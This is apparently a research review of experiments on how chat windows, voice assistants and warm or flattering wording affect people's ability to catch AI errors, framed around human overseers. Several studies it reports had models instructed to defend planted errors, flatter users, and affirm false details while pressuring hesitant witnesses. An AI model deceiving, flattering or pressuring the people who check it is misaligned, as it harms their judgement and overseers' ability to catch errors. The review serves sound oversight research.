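Half of the October participants saw versions without the names and logos of ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia. Removing the branding made no detectable difference to credibility or to the effect of format on discernment (p = 0.855). Wikipedia's reputation therefore doesn't seem to explain why people judged its entries more carefully. But people could still tell from the appearance of the unbranded versions whether they were looking at an encyclopedia or a chatbot.

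Participants rated the same information as more credible when it came from a chatbot or a voice assistant than from an online encyclopedia. Yet when asked at the end how trustworthy they found each kind of source in general, they rated online encyclopedias highest, with no significant difference between chatbots and voice assistants.

Social presence is one possible reason. In June it averaged 2.49 out of 7 for the encyclopedia, 3.72 for typed chat and 3.41 for voice. The October figures were similar. People who felt more social presence also gave higher credibility ratings. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, linked part of the effect of format to social presence.

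That is weak evidence that social presence makes people believe a chatbot more. Nobody varied social presence independently of format, and participants rated it only after judging all the answers, so finding the answers convincing could have made the source seem more intelligent. The analysis also concerned average credibility, not discernment. Even if social presence does make people believe a chatbot more, that doesn't explain why they would lose some of their ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Voice also produced no more social presence than typed chat, although people found voice more credible in June.

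The fluency account fits the results less well. Participants found speech harder to process than text, but they found voice more credible than the encyclopedia in both experiments, which is consistent with earlier work on smart speakers by Gaiser and Utz. Transience fits better, but it predicts that voice will also be worse than typed chat, which happened only in the June experiment.

Participants watched somebody else's conversation and could not ask questions themselves. Anderl and colleagues expect chat to have a stronger effect in real use, where a chatbot's wording is more conversational and users may feel more social presence. They may be right, but real users can also question a sentence that looks odd, which might weaken the effect.

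Studies of political persuasion give mixed evidence on whether a conversation changes people's minds more than a fixed message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two models shifted opinions 41% and 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports similar shifts from static and interactive persuasion. Conversations can include arguments that a fixed message doesn't, so a difference between the two may not come from the format.

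### Health claims as an article, a chat or a forum post

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero showed 405 people four short health texts in Polish. Each person saw all four as images of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5. One text correctly stated that bathing the feet in warm water can help reduce a fever, and another that vitamin C does not prevent infections. The two false texts promoted urine therapy and stated that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication.

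| Format | True claims | False claims | Discernment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 (0.84 to 1.15) |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 (0.38 to 0.69) |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.54) |

The last column comes from the reported comparisons between true and false claims, so the article's figure is 0.99 rather than the 1.00 that the rounded averages give. Discernment in the chat was a little over half that with the article, and discernment in the forum was a little over a third. Nearly all of the loss came from higher ratings of false claims, while ratings of true claims did not differ significantly between formats.

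The chat made people less doubtful of false claims, but this mostly didn't show in average credibility, which was 2.67 for the article and 2.82 for the chat, not a significant difference. False claims still scored below the midpoint of 3 in every format, so on average the chat did not bring people to believe them. Among the 146 people who saw the chat, more frequent users of language models rated the false claims about the same as everyone else, so experience didn't seem to protect them.

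The choice of topics is the main weakness. In the British experiments every topic appeared in both an accurate and a faulty version, but here urine therapy was always false and vitamin C always true, so comparing true and false claims also means comparing topics. If the chat format made one of the two false claims more believable, perhaps because people are used to asking chatbots about blood pressure, the result would look like a loss of discernment. The true claim about foot baths also has less evidence behind it than the one about vitamin C.

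The experiment used still images, so participants could not follow a link or scroll through a thread, as they might in real life. But because nothing moved on the screen, the experiment shows that discernment can fall without any typing animation. The British experiments couldn't show this because their chat was typed out on screen.

The article came with a photograph and sharing buttons, and the chat had no pictures. A photograph could explain the result only if it made false claims less credible without affecting the credibility of true ones. This could happen if a picture beside a claim about urine therapy made the claim look like clickbait, but that isn't the most natural explanation.

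The forum post is harder to interpret. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero included it to check whether any conversational format would raise credibility, even without an AI. But the post had voting buttons and a username that suggested health expertise, and they acknowledge that participants may have taken the writer for a doctor. This makes it a poor check, because apparent expertise could also raise credibility.

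### What a source label does by itself

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed every group the same layout and changed only the stated author. They asked 505 Americans to judge the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. People who saw no label rated the fallacious comments 2.40 out of 5 for logical accuracy, people who believed an AI had written them rated them 2.53, and people who saw a human label rated them 3.35.

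Sound comments averaged 3.84 and scored about the same under every label, so the gap between sound and fallacious comments was roughly 1.4 points without a label and 0.5 with a human label. The forum post also made flawed content more credible and left the credibility of sound content unchanged. Its author was human and apparently an expert, which could explain much of the forum result even if the conversational format had no effect.

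The same explanation doesn't work for the ChatGPT window, because an AI label hardly changed the ratings in that experiment and has lowered them in others. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. Half of them saw a line at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article, which lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports that people trusted health information more with a human label than with an AI label.

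False claims did worse in a news article than in a ChatGPT window, even though most readers would assume a person wrote the article. Labels alone should not have produced this result, and the AI label may even have hidden part of the effect of chat.

### Text without errors

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues showed 606 people four texts, on subjects such as Canada and the US Senate, as images of a ChatGPT window, a plain page or a Wikipedia page. Ratings of competence (p = 0.998) and trustworthiness (p = 0.853) were almost identical across the three formats. People also read at about the same speed and made equally few mistakes on comprehension questions.

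Huschens and colleagues probably found no effect of the chat format because they planted no errors and had checked the texts for major mistakes. The Polish experiment also found no difference between formats for true claims. In Huschens and colleagues' study, median trustworthiness was 4.25 out of 5 on every screen, which left little room for chat to raise it. Their study therefore shows that a chat window doesn't make correct text more credible, but it can't show what happens with incorrect text. Anderl and colleagues suggest that the chat in that study did not feel conversational enough, which is less convincing because the Polish experiment also used still images and did find an effect.

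The experiment separates the effect of wording from that of layout. Half of the texts came from Wikipedia and half from ChatGPT, and people rated the ChatGPT texts as clearer and more engaging. In a real product, clearer wording could add to any effect of the chat window.

### Information that a source withholds

Conversation seems to make people more critical in one respect. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) asked 1,811 people to imagine choosing a restaurant in Los Angeles. Participants saw a page from the review site Yelp, heard a recorded phone call with the restaurant, or did both. The restaurant's hygiene grade was A, B, C or missing.

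When the grade was missing, people who heard the call were much less willing to eat there than people who saw the page, and more of them later remembered that it was missing. Willingness fell further when the employee paused before saying "I'm not prepared to share that information". The call had less effect on people who also saw the page. It also made people respond more strongly to the grades themselves, with higher ratings for an A and lower ones for a C, but this did not recur in a second experiment that used only A and B.

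That second experiment, with 905 people, replaced the employee with Google Assistant, either as a recording or as screenshots of a written chat. Both made people warier of a missing grade than the Yelp page did, the recording more so than the chat. However, the page read "Not Reported by Owner", while the assistant said that the owner had decided not to report the grade, which makes the omission sound more deliberate. A third experiment, with 801 people, was about hiring a dog walker. It used the same sentence in both formats and found the same effect, but it tested only voice, not written chat.

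These results are compatible with people being less discerning in chat. Gurney and colleagues argue that people in a conversation think about why the other party said one thing and not another, so a refusal looks like an attempt to hide something. A false statement gives no such signal. Someone who brings the habits of conversation to a chatbot could easily trust its statements too much and be quick to suspect it when it declines to answer.

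This would help an overseer only when the gap is visible, as it was in all three experiments, where the source stated that something was missing. A chatbot may leave a dangerous drug interaction out of a fluent answer without saying so, and these experiments give no evidence that a chat format would help anyone notice. The choices were also hypothetical, and the data are from 2017 and 2019, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot.

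### Chat, label or visual details

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) recorded people's decisions, whereas the experiments above all collected ratings or imagined choices. 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some could open explanations of the advice on a dashboard. Others got explanations from the same methods in a scripted chat with buttons, or in a free-form chat written by a language model.

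Relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers that people kept after receiving wrong advice, was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard, 0.23 with the scripted chat and 0.11 with the free chat. The dashboard and the scripted chat did not differ significantly, but with about 61 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.2. Self-reliance was significantly lower with the free chat than with the dashboard. The free chat combined the chat layout with a language model's fluent wording and the freedom to ask anything, so what the chatbot writes may affect decisions more than the layout does.

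The AI label is the least likely explanation for the ratings, because on its own it leaves belief unchanged or lowers it. The effect doesn't require brand names or typing animation, though animation may have added to it in the British experiments. Visual details remain a possible explanation, but no single detail, such as the photograph, explains why discernment was lower in chat than on a plain encyclopedia page in one study and lower than in an illustrated news article in the other. The question-and-reply format is the best remaining explanation for the ChatGPT results. The forum result may be due more to the apparent expert.

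It is also possible that chat does no harm and articles do some good. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that an article's layout may prompt more reflective reading. If so, a company would help its overseers by laying out AI output as a document, whereas if chat is at fault, almost any other format would do. Several control conditions are missing from this research:

- Faulty text on a plain page, to show whether chat lowers discernment or articles raise it.
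- A chat reply that appears all at once and an encyclopedia entry that types itself out, to separate layout from animation.
- A chat window in which a human expert answers and an article with an AI label, to separate layout from source.
- An article without a photograph and a forum post with a neutral username, to remove the most obvious visual differences.

Participants in such an experiment should also mark the errors they notice, so that researchers don't mistake general suspicion for detection.

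## Experiments with live chatbots that make mistakes

The same-text experiments kept the wording fixed, but a real chatbot writes each answer to fit the question, and writes more if the user doubts it. Users can also leave the chat and look something up. Experiments with live chatbots let both happen and record what people do about errors. But the wording usually changes along with the format, so the chat format itself may explain little of any difference between groups.

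### A written answer or a list of links

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, had 90 American crowd workers choose delivery vehicles by finding out which SUV in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine that returned links. The others used a tool that answered in sentences and was built on GPT-3.5, the best OpenAI model available to developers when the experiment ran in spring 2023. Everyone got the same fifth pair, which included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because GPT-3.5 tended to give that car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

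On the first four pairs, people chose correctly about 95% of the time with the model and 92% with ordinary search, which was not a significant difference. The model cut the average time on these pairs from 3.4 minutes to 1.6 minutes per pair. On the fifth pair, accuracy was 47% with the model and 93% with ordinary search.

Of the 51 people who used GPT-3.5, 24 (47%) got right answers and chose the right car. The other 27 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car, so none of them caught the mistake, although GPT-3.5 had listed oddly little space for a large SUV. Its answer depended on how people phrased the question, and most of those misled after a single query had pasted in the question they were given. People rated the two tools about equally reliable.

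This was one error about one car. It came after four pairs on which the tool had usually been right, and participants' pay didn't depend on accuracy. A current model would be less likely to make this particular mistake, but we don't know whether people would be any better at noticing it.

Spatharioti and colleagues deliberately stopped the tool from holding a conversation, so they were comparing a finished answer with a list of links. None of the gap between 93% and 47% is therefore evidence about chat format. The search users also saw better information. Their 93% shows that ordinary search led them to the right figures, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed the tool's wrong figure.

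*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes two related comparisons. Si and colleagues found that people checked claims faster with ChatGPT's explanations than with Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but did worse when the explanation was wrong. Liang and colleagues found no difference in performance between Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search over 24 tasks, although people felt more successful with the chat.

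### Search one click away

Outside an experiment, people can usually use a chatbot and a search engine together. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people both. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4.1, which was right on three questions and wrong on the other three, and a button that opened a Google search for the question. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy, and a browser extension recorded which web pages they visited.

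Everyone had the search button, so the experiment can't show whether easy access to search reduced reliance on the chatbot. Participants still relied on it a good deal. Other things being equal, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on medical questions by Kim, Liao and colleagues, in which web searches reduced blind agreement with an AI. But people with the AI looked things up less often than people without it, and were less accurate.

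Whether someone checked the chatbot's answers depended almost entirely on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. About 13% neither opened a page nor sent the chatbot a message. People were no more likely to open an ordinary web page when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right (p = .922).

A second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, using GPT-3, found a similar pattern in a small group. Nineteen people who saw plain answers asked for the whole comparison in their first query for two pairs of cars in a row. The tool was right about the first pair and wrong about the second, but only two of the 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question each time. In both experiments, people seemed to check answers more out of habit than because an answer looked suspicious.

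Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources and more likely to question the chatbot itself. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as a cause of this behavior, but they measured it after the six questions. Someone who had looked up the answers and found several wrong would reasonably report less trust, so checking may have lowered trust. Familiarity with AI terms such as "hallucination" didn't predict checking, but it was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was wrong.

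Checking didn't help much either. The number of ordinary web pages people opened was unrelated to their accuracy. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI as a check. But these people did no better on questions where they consulted other AI tools more than usual, so they may have been better at this kind of task anyway.

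The answers were also unusually hard to look up. The researchers chose topics on which sources conflict, and when the chatbot was wrong, it gave the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers count 2009, in France, as correct, but the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, in Estonia, which many sources also give. A participant who searched could therefore find the chatbot's error repeated and accept it. The researchers had planned to reuse questions that earlier models got wrong, but newer models answered most of them correctly. If the errors that remain in better models are often ones the web repeats, a quick search will be a weaker check than it used to be.

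The results probably understate overreliance, because the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. That is a sensible way to remove careless survey-takers, but it would also remove an overseer who approves everything quickly. Most people also dropped out when they learned they had to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

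### How people work when they miss errors

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people work. They gave 77 people from two universities a chatbot built on GPT-4 and a search engine. Participants ranked survival equipment for the moon and the desert, summarised a science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

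The researchers instructed the model to give a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts about the article and 20 false travel details, and to defend these errors if challenged. For the article and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking, they compared how well each person did with and without the chatbot.

Software then grouped similar 10- to 60-second stretches of clicks, scrolling and typing. Of the 154 groups, 18 passed the researchers' reliability checks and were associated with clearly high or low overreliance. The researchers interpreted these 18 groups as five patterns.

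| Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasting long passages unedited, five or six times a minute | Pasting one to three times a minute, sometimes editing afterwards |
| Article and trip | No matching pattern | Reading the task closely at the start |
| Ranking | Going back to the chatbot for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking the items alone |
| Article | Scrolling quickly and pasting large blocks | Making small edits at particular places |
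| Ranking | Pausing, questioning the chatbot, then accepting its answer | No matching pattern |

The link between pasting and overreliance is partly built into the measure, since anyone who pastes a whole passage keeps every error in it. Reading the task first is more informative, because people did it before they could have copied anything. Several participants with low overreliance said they had a rough answer in mind before they turned to the chatbot, which would have given them something to compare its answer with. But the study is correlational, and more able or motivated people may both read the task first and overrely less. Participants also had only 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, with a warning that their pay might fall if they didn't take the work seriously. Some may have pasted because they thought they were supposed to. Liu and colleagues say they don't have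 enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

The last pattern in the table covers only nine people, but it depends most on conversation, because a static page can't respond to objections. These participants noticed that something might be wrong and asked sensible questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", yet still relied heavily on the chatbot. One explained that they had discussed their disagreement with it and "it convinced me". GPT-4 defended its errors because the researchers had told it to. If it had admitted them, the same questions would have worked as checks, so the result has more to do with how the chatbot answered objections than with the chat layout. No group saw the same errors in a static document, so the study can't show whether chat made the errors harder to catch.

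### Warmth

Half of the participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues saw the chatbot's answers in a warm style. The researchers had the model rewrite its neutral answers with emojis and emotional words, and added "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end. When the answer was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it (p = .030). For an otherwise average participant, the estimates imply agreement with about half of the wrong answers, up from about a third. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is wide, from about 1.1 to 3.9.

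Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth therefore probably made people more agreeable in general rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who agrees more with everything will still let more errors through.

Accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong did not fall significantly. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one. Both groups used the same chat window, so the difference in agreement came from the wording, not the chat format. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of praising the user from that of the emojis or the generally friendly tone.

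### Explanations on a dashboard and in a chat

The loan experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to isolating the chat format, because the dashboard and the scripted chat used the same explanation methods. GPT-4 wrote the replies in the free chat. Another group used a scripted chat with limited personalisation, which asked people to compare the explanations with the features of the application they had said mattered most to them.

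| How people got explanations | Average minutes spent | Final answers matching the AI | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 22 | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 34 | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scripted chat | 52 | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Personalised scripted chat | 45 | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Free chat with GPT-4 | 62 | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Adding explanations of any kind caused the largest drop in self-reliance. Neither moving them from a dashboard into a scripted chat nor personalising the chat made a significant difference to either reliance ratio. The abstract says that people understood the AI better and trusted it more with the conversational interface than with the dashboard, but the tests showed no significant difference in understanding or trust.

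There is only weak evidence that GPT-4's wording caused the lowest score, although it is the most obvious explanation. The difference in self-reliance between the GPT-4 chat and the scripted chat was not statistically significant, and He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each person's self-reliance score is based on at most three decisions.

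People with the GPT-4 chat spent the longest on the task, so haste doesn't explain the result. They were also the worst of the groups with explanations at identifying which features had driven the AI's advice. He and colleagues suggest an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. If so, a long and pleasant conversation about a recommendation could make overseers feel well informed without helping them check it. A trust questionnaire probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, since people with the GPT-4 chat tended to report slightly less trust than people with the dashboard.

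### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied memory errors. Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups of 50 then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

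One group answered questions in an online form, and another answered the same questions in a scripted chat that gave no feedback. A third group talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that asked the questions and commented on each answer. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all repeated it a week later. The table shows the average number of the five false details that people said they remembered.

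| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chat | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These figures are shares of the misleading details, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of people. On the same day, the GPT-4 chatbot produced significantly more false memories than either the form or the scripted chat. A week later, the gap between the chatbot and control groups had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group's errors had nearly doubled.

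Chan and colleagues had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to affirm the false details, and it also flattered witnesses and pressured those who hesitated. When a witness said yes to the question about the car, it replied that the answer was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and called the witness's attention to detail "commendable". When another witness doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot said that this didn't match "the records we have". That witness later reported seeing a tattoo.

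Format and content therefore changed together, and the difference in content is enough to explain the result. Chan and colleagues cite earlier witness research in which confirming feedback also increased false memories. To isolate the effect of conversation, the study would have needed a group that saw the same comments printed on the form after each answer. Another group could have talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that asked the questions without judging the answers.

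Comparing the form with the scripted chat is the better test of format. The two did not differ significantly (p = 0.594), but the observed gap was five percentage points, and with 50 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting only gaps of about 12 points or more. People in the scripted chat also believed they were talking to an AI police chatbot, which might have given its questions more authority.

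The results from the scripted chats in the loan and witness experiments therefore don't contradict those of Anderl and colleagues, who needed more than a thousand people to find fairly small losses of discernment. The GPT-4 interviewer had a larger effect, which suggests that confirming a mistake matters more than the chat layout.

The witness experiment also points to a risk that the other studies don't measure. An overseer who reads a case file and then discusses it with a chatbot relies on memory to judge what the chatbot writes. If the chatbot confidently repeats a false detail, the overseer may remember it as part of the file, and would then have to reread the file to notice the error.

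## Experiments on spoken answers

Someone who hears an answer usually has to judge it from memory. Anderl and colleagues found that people were worse at telling accurate answers from faulty ones when they heard the answers than when they read them as encyclopedia entries. In several other experiments, people rated spoken information a little more favourably than written. Few of these experiments included errors. The best evidence on whether listeners catch errors dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

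### Smart speakers and search results

*Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) reports an experiment run twice in Germany, with 399 people and then with 398. Participants rated six answers from an invented product called Yoursearch on how authentic, believable and accurate they were, from 1 to 7. One group read the answers as search-engine snippets, and the other heard Alexa's voice read out the same words. Three answers were accurate and three contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf.

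| Experiment | Format | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Text | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| First | Voice | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
| Second | Text | 5.75 | 5.25 | 0.50 |
| Second | Voice | 5.86 | 5.55 | 0.31 |

The figures come from the paper's statistical models; the averages in its text differ slightly but show the same pattern. Discernment was more than a third lower with voice in both experiments (p = .009 and p = .013), mostly because people rated the false answers higher. But people were lenient in both formats, and false answers scored above 5 even in print.

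The accurate and false answers were about different questions, so the topics may explain part of the gap between them. Anderl and colleagues' result doesn't have this weakness because they tested both versions of each answer.

Each answer named a reputable source, a less reputable one or none. In both experiments, spoken answers with no source were rated about as credible as those with a reputable source. In print, leaving out the source lowered credibility in the first experiment but made almost no difference in the second. Listeners may not notice that a source is missing, and Gaiser and Utz point out that smart speakers often don't name one.

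*Hearing or Reading*, a short article by Utz for the University of Tübingen, describes false information as "far more credible" when a voice assistant reads it out. This overstates the difference, which was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. However, people often talk to a smart speaker while doing something else, which could make them less critical than participants in the experiments, who had nothing else to do while they listened.

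Gaiser continued this work in a doctoral thesis, defended in March 2026. According to *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary by her former research institute, IWM, the thesis also covers smart speakers' limited interactivity and how their answers are worded. Gaiser found that people rarely question a smart speaker's answers. She suggests adding interactive functions for verifying answers, but warns that they work only if people use them. This is a serious limitation because participants in the search experiment by Yazan and colleagues were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot was wrong.

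### Speech with the text still on the screen

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,165 American adults asked an imitation chatbot 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the answers in a chat window, and some also heard a synthetic voice read them out. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

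People who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate. They could also read the answers, so being unable to reread them can't explain the higher ratings. But the voice made no significant difference to how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere. With a sample this large, even small effects can be statistically significant.

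The word "I" did not make the system seem more human-like. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggests an expert in the first case and a personal opinion in the second.

People who found the system more human-like also trusted it more, but this correlation doesn't show that human likeness causes trust. The voice made the system seem more human-like without detectably raising trust. The experiment also didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so the voice could have raised belief in both equally.

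Two smaller experiments give little sign that voice raises trust. Tessitore and colleagues had people use ChatGPT by text or by speech and then answer nine questions about it. Ratings of general trust in technology were higher after speech (p = .019), but ratings of truthfulness and doubts about accuracy were not. One significant result out of nine could easily be chance. The reported effect size implies only about 65 participants if each person used one format, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in the other answers. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo asked 180 people to imagine getting a recommendation from an assistant. Those who got it from a smart speaker worried most about security, so a voice can also make people warier of the device.

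### Spoken recommendations and new technologies

*Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* (Reese, 2023), written for Stanford's business school, describes experiments by Shwetha Mariadassou, Chris Bechler and Jonathan Levav. People were more likely to follow a recommendation for a product such as a beer or a blender when they heard it than when they read it. The effect was small but consistent, and it also occurred with computer-generated voices.

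In one version, people read the recommendation as text, with each word disappearing shortly after it appeared. They followed it as often as people who heard it, so the effect doesn't require a voice. The researchers think people feel an urge to act on information that is about to vanish. This differs from being unable to check for errors, because a listener could remember every word of a recommendation and still feel hurried into accepting it.

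The messages were short, and people chose soon after getting them. An overseer who has to approve an action as soon as a voice proposes it is in a similar position, and could reduce any urge to go along with it by waiting before deciding. A recommendation for one beer over another is neither right nor wrong, so the experiments don't show whether listeners would follow more bad advice than readers.

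Hearing about a technology rather than reading about it can also make it seem safer. In three experiments, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023, *Language modality influences risk perception*) had 984 people read or hear the advantages and disadvantages of technologies such as vaccine strips and a new flu drug, then rate the risk and benefit of each from 1 to 9.

In the first experiment, listeners rated the benefits 2.37 points above the risks on average, and readers rated them 1.62 points above. In the second, the gaps were 2.03 points for listeners and 1.50 for readers. Listeners also reported more positive feelings about the technologies, which partly explained why their gap was larger. In a third experiment, the effect appeared for new technologies but not for familiar ones such as nuclear energy and pesticides.

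The speakers were human. In the first experiment, readers also saw the speaker's picture and heard him give the instructions, so liking him is unlikely to explain the result. The descriptions contained no planted errors, and listeners may have weighed the same facts more favourably. This would matter to an overseer who has to judge whether an AI's plan is too risky, even if everything the AI says about the plan is true. The third experiment suggests that overseers would be more open to this influence when the kind of plan is unfamiliar to them.

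### Accent, sound quality and human-like voices

A system's accent can affect whether people rely on it. Cohn and colleagues describe an experiment by Torre and colleagues in which people invested more money with a system that had a standard southern British accent than with systems that had regional accents, such as Liverpool or Birmingham, but only when the system gave them good returns. The accent apparently didn't make up for poor results that people could see, but overseers often don't find out whether an answer was right.

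Poor sound makes a message less convincing. Scientific American reports that Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz played people the same recording of a researcher with good and bad audio. Listeners thought less of both the researcher and the research when the audio was bad. The report gives no evidence that bad audio helped listeners find mistakes, and an overseer who discounts a bad recording may reject correct information as readily as false.

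*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) reports that changing how a synthetic Mandarin voice sounds could influence people's decisions even when the words stayed the same. The effect depended on the situation and on what the voice was meant to achieve.

Schmitt (2025), in *How far should we trust the voice of AI?*, argues that the more lifelike a voice is, the more people overestimate what the system can do. She reviewed earlier research and real products but did not test whether people catch errors. Two results suggest that a voice doesn't have to sound human to influence listeners. In Mariadassou's experiments, people thought human voices more intelligent than artificial ones, but still found artificial voices more persuasive than text. Hebbel-Seeger (2026), in *Voices of Authority?!*, played the same AI-generated podcast to 60 people and told only some of them that an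 AI had made it. Those who knew reported less need to check the facts. The study was small and measured only what people said they would do, but it suggests that telling listeners a voice is artificial won't necessarily make them more careful.

### Accepting or rejecting spoken answers

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, directly measured how well people decide which answers to accept. They gave crowd workers 40 factual questions with answers from a system that was right half the time. Participants accepted or rejected each answer, gaining 15 cents for accepting a right one and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Each of the seven groups had 75 people. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

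| What came with the answer | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | Not tested |
| The system's confidence | 68.1% | Not tested |
| Confidence and one sentence from Wikipedia | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

Listeners did as well as readers when the evidence was one sentence, which took about 15 seconds to hear. When it was a passage of 30 to 40 seconds, they did significantly worse than people who read the same passage. Those readers accepted 30% of wrong answers. People who heard only the system's confidence accepted 40%, and listeners who heard the passage did not accept significantly fewer.

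The length of the spoken evidence seems to matter more than the voice itself, as we would expect if the main problem is following and remembering speech. If a voice made people generally gullible, it should have done so with the single sentence too. But being able to reread the evidence doesn't guarantee that people will. One wrong answer gave 30 as the number of baseball teams in the National League, while the evidence said that 30 teams play in two leagues, with 15 in each. Rereading that sentence would expose the error, yet many people missed it in both formats.

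The listeners' opinions alone would not have revealed most of the problem. Nearly 65% of those who heard the passage thought it was too long, but the share who found it helpful was about the same as in the other spoken groups with evidence.

The task was easier than real oversight in two ways. Half of the answers were wrong, so participants had reason to expect errors, and the researchers removed questions for which a correct answer came with unconvincing evidence. The questions were short, and participants could not ask the system to explain its answers.

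### Current voice modes

Current voice assistants allow much more interaction than the recordings in most of these experiments. *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* (Sweezy, 2026) describes a system OpenAI launched in July 2026 that doesn't require people to take turns speaking. In September, OpenAI announced a version for other developers in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. This version can pass reasoning and actions to other models and tools, so a person can direct an AI agent entirely by talking. Being able to interrupt could help an overseer get a sentence repeated, but only if they notice that they need to hear it again.

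*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested live spoken conversation with 616 people in Britain. Most of them talked about feminism for around ten minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, while a control group only recorded their own views. When the researchers told the model to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, people moved 0.96 points towards that view on an 11-point scale, compared with the control group. When the model held that feminism had gone too far, people moved 0.38 points the other way. When it had no assigned position, they still moved 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough.

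The model's flattery was unrelated to how far people changed their minds, but people it flattered rated it as more persuasive. The model flattered people in about nine out of ten conversations, which left few without flattery for comparison. Even so, the result is another reason not to rely on what people say about a voice's influence.

The preceding experiment had no text group, so it doesn't show whether speech persuades more than writing. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that a language model changed people's minds in both text and audio conversations. The model persuaded the 24 people in the audio group even though they could see a transcript while they talked. No group had audio without a transcript, so the transcript may still have weakened the effect.

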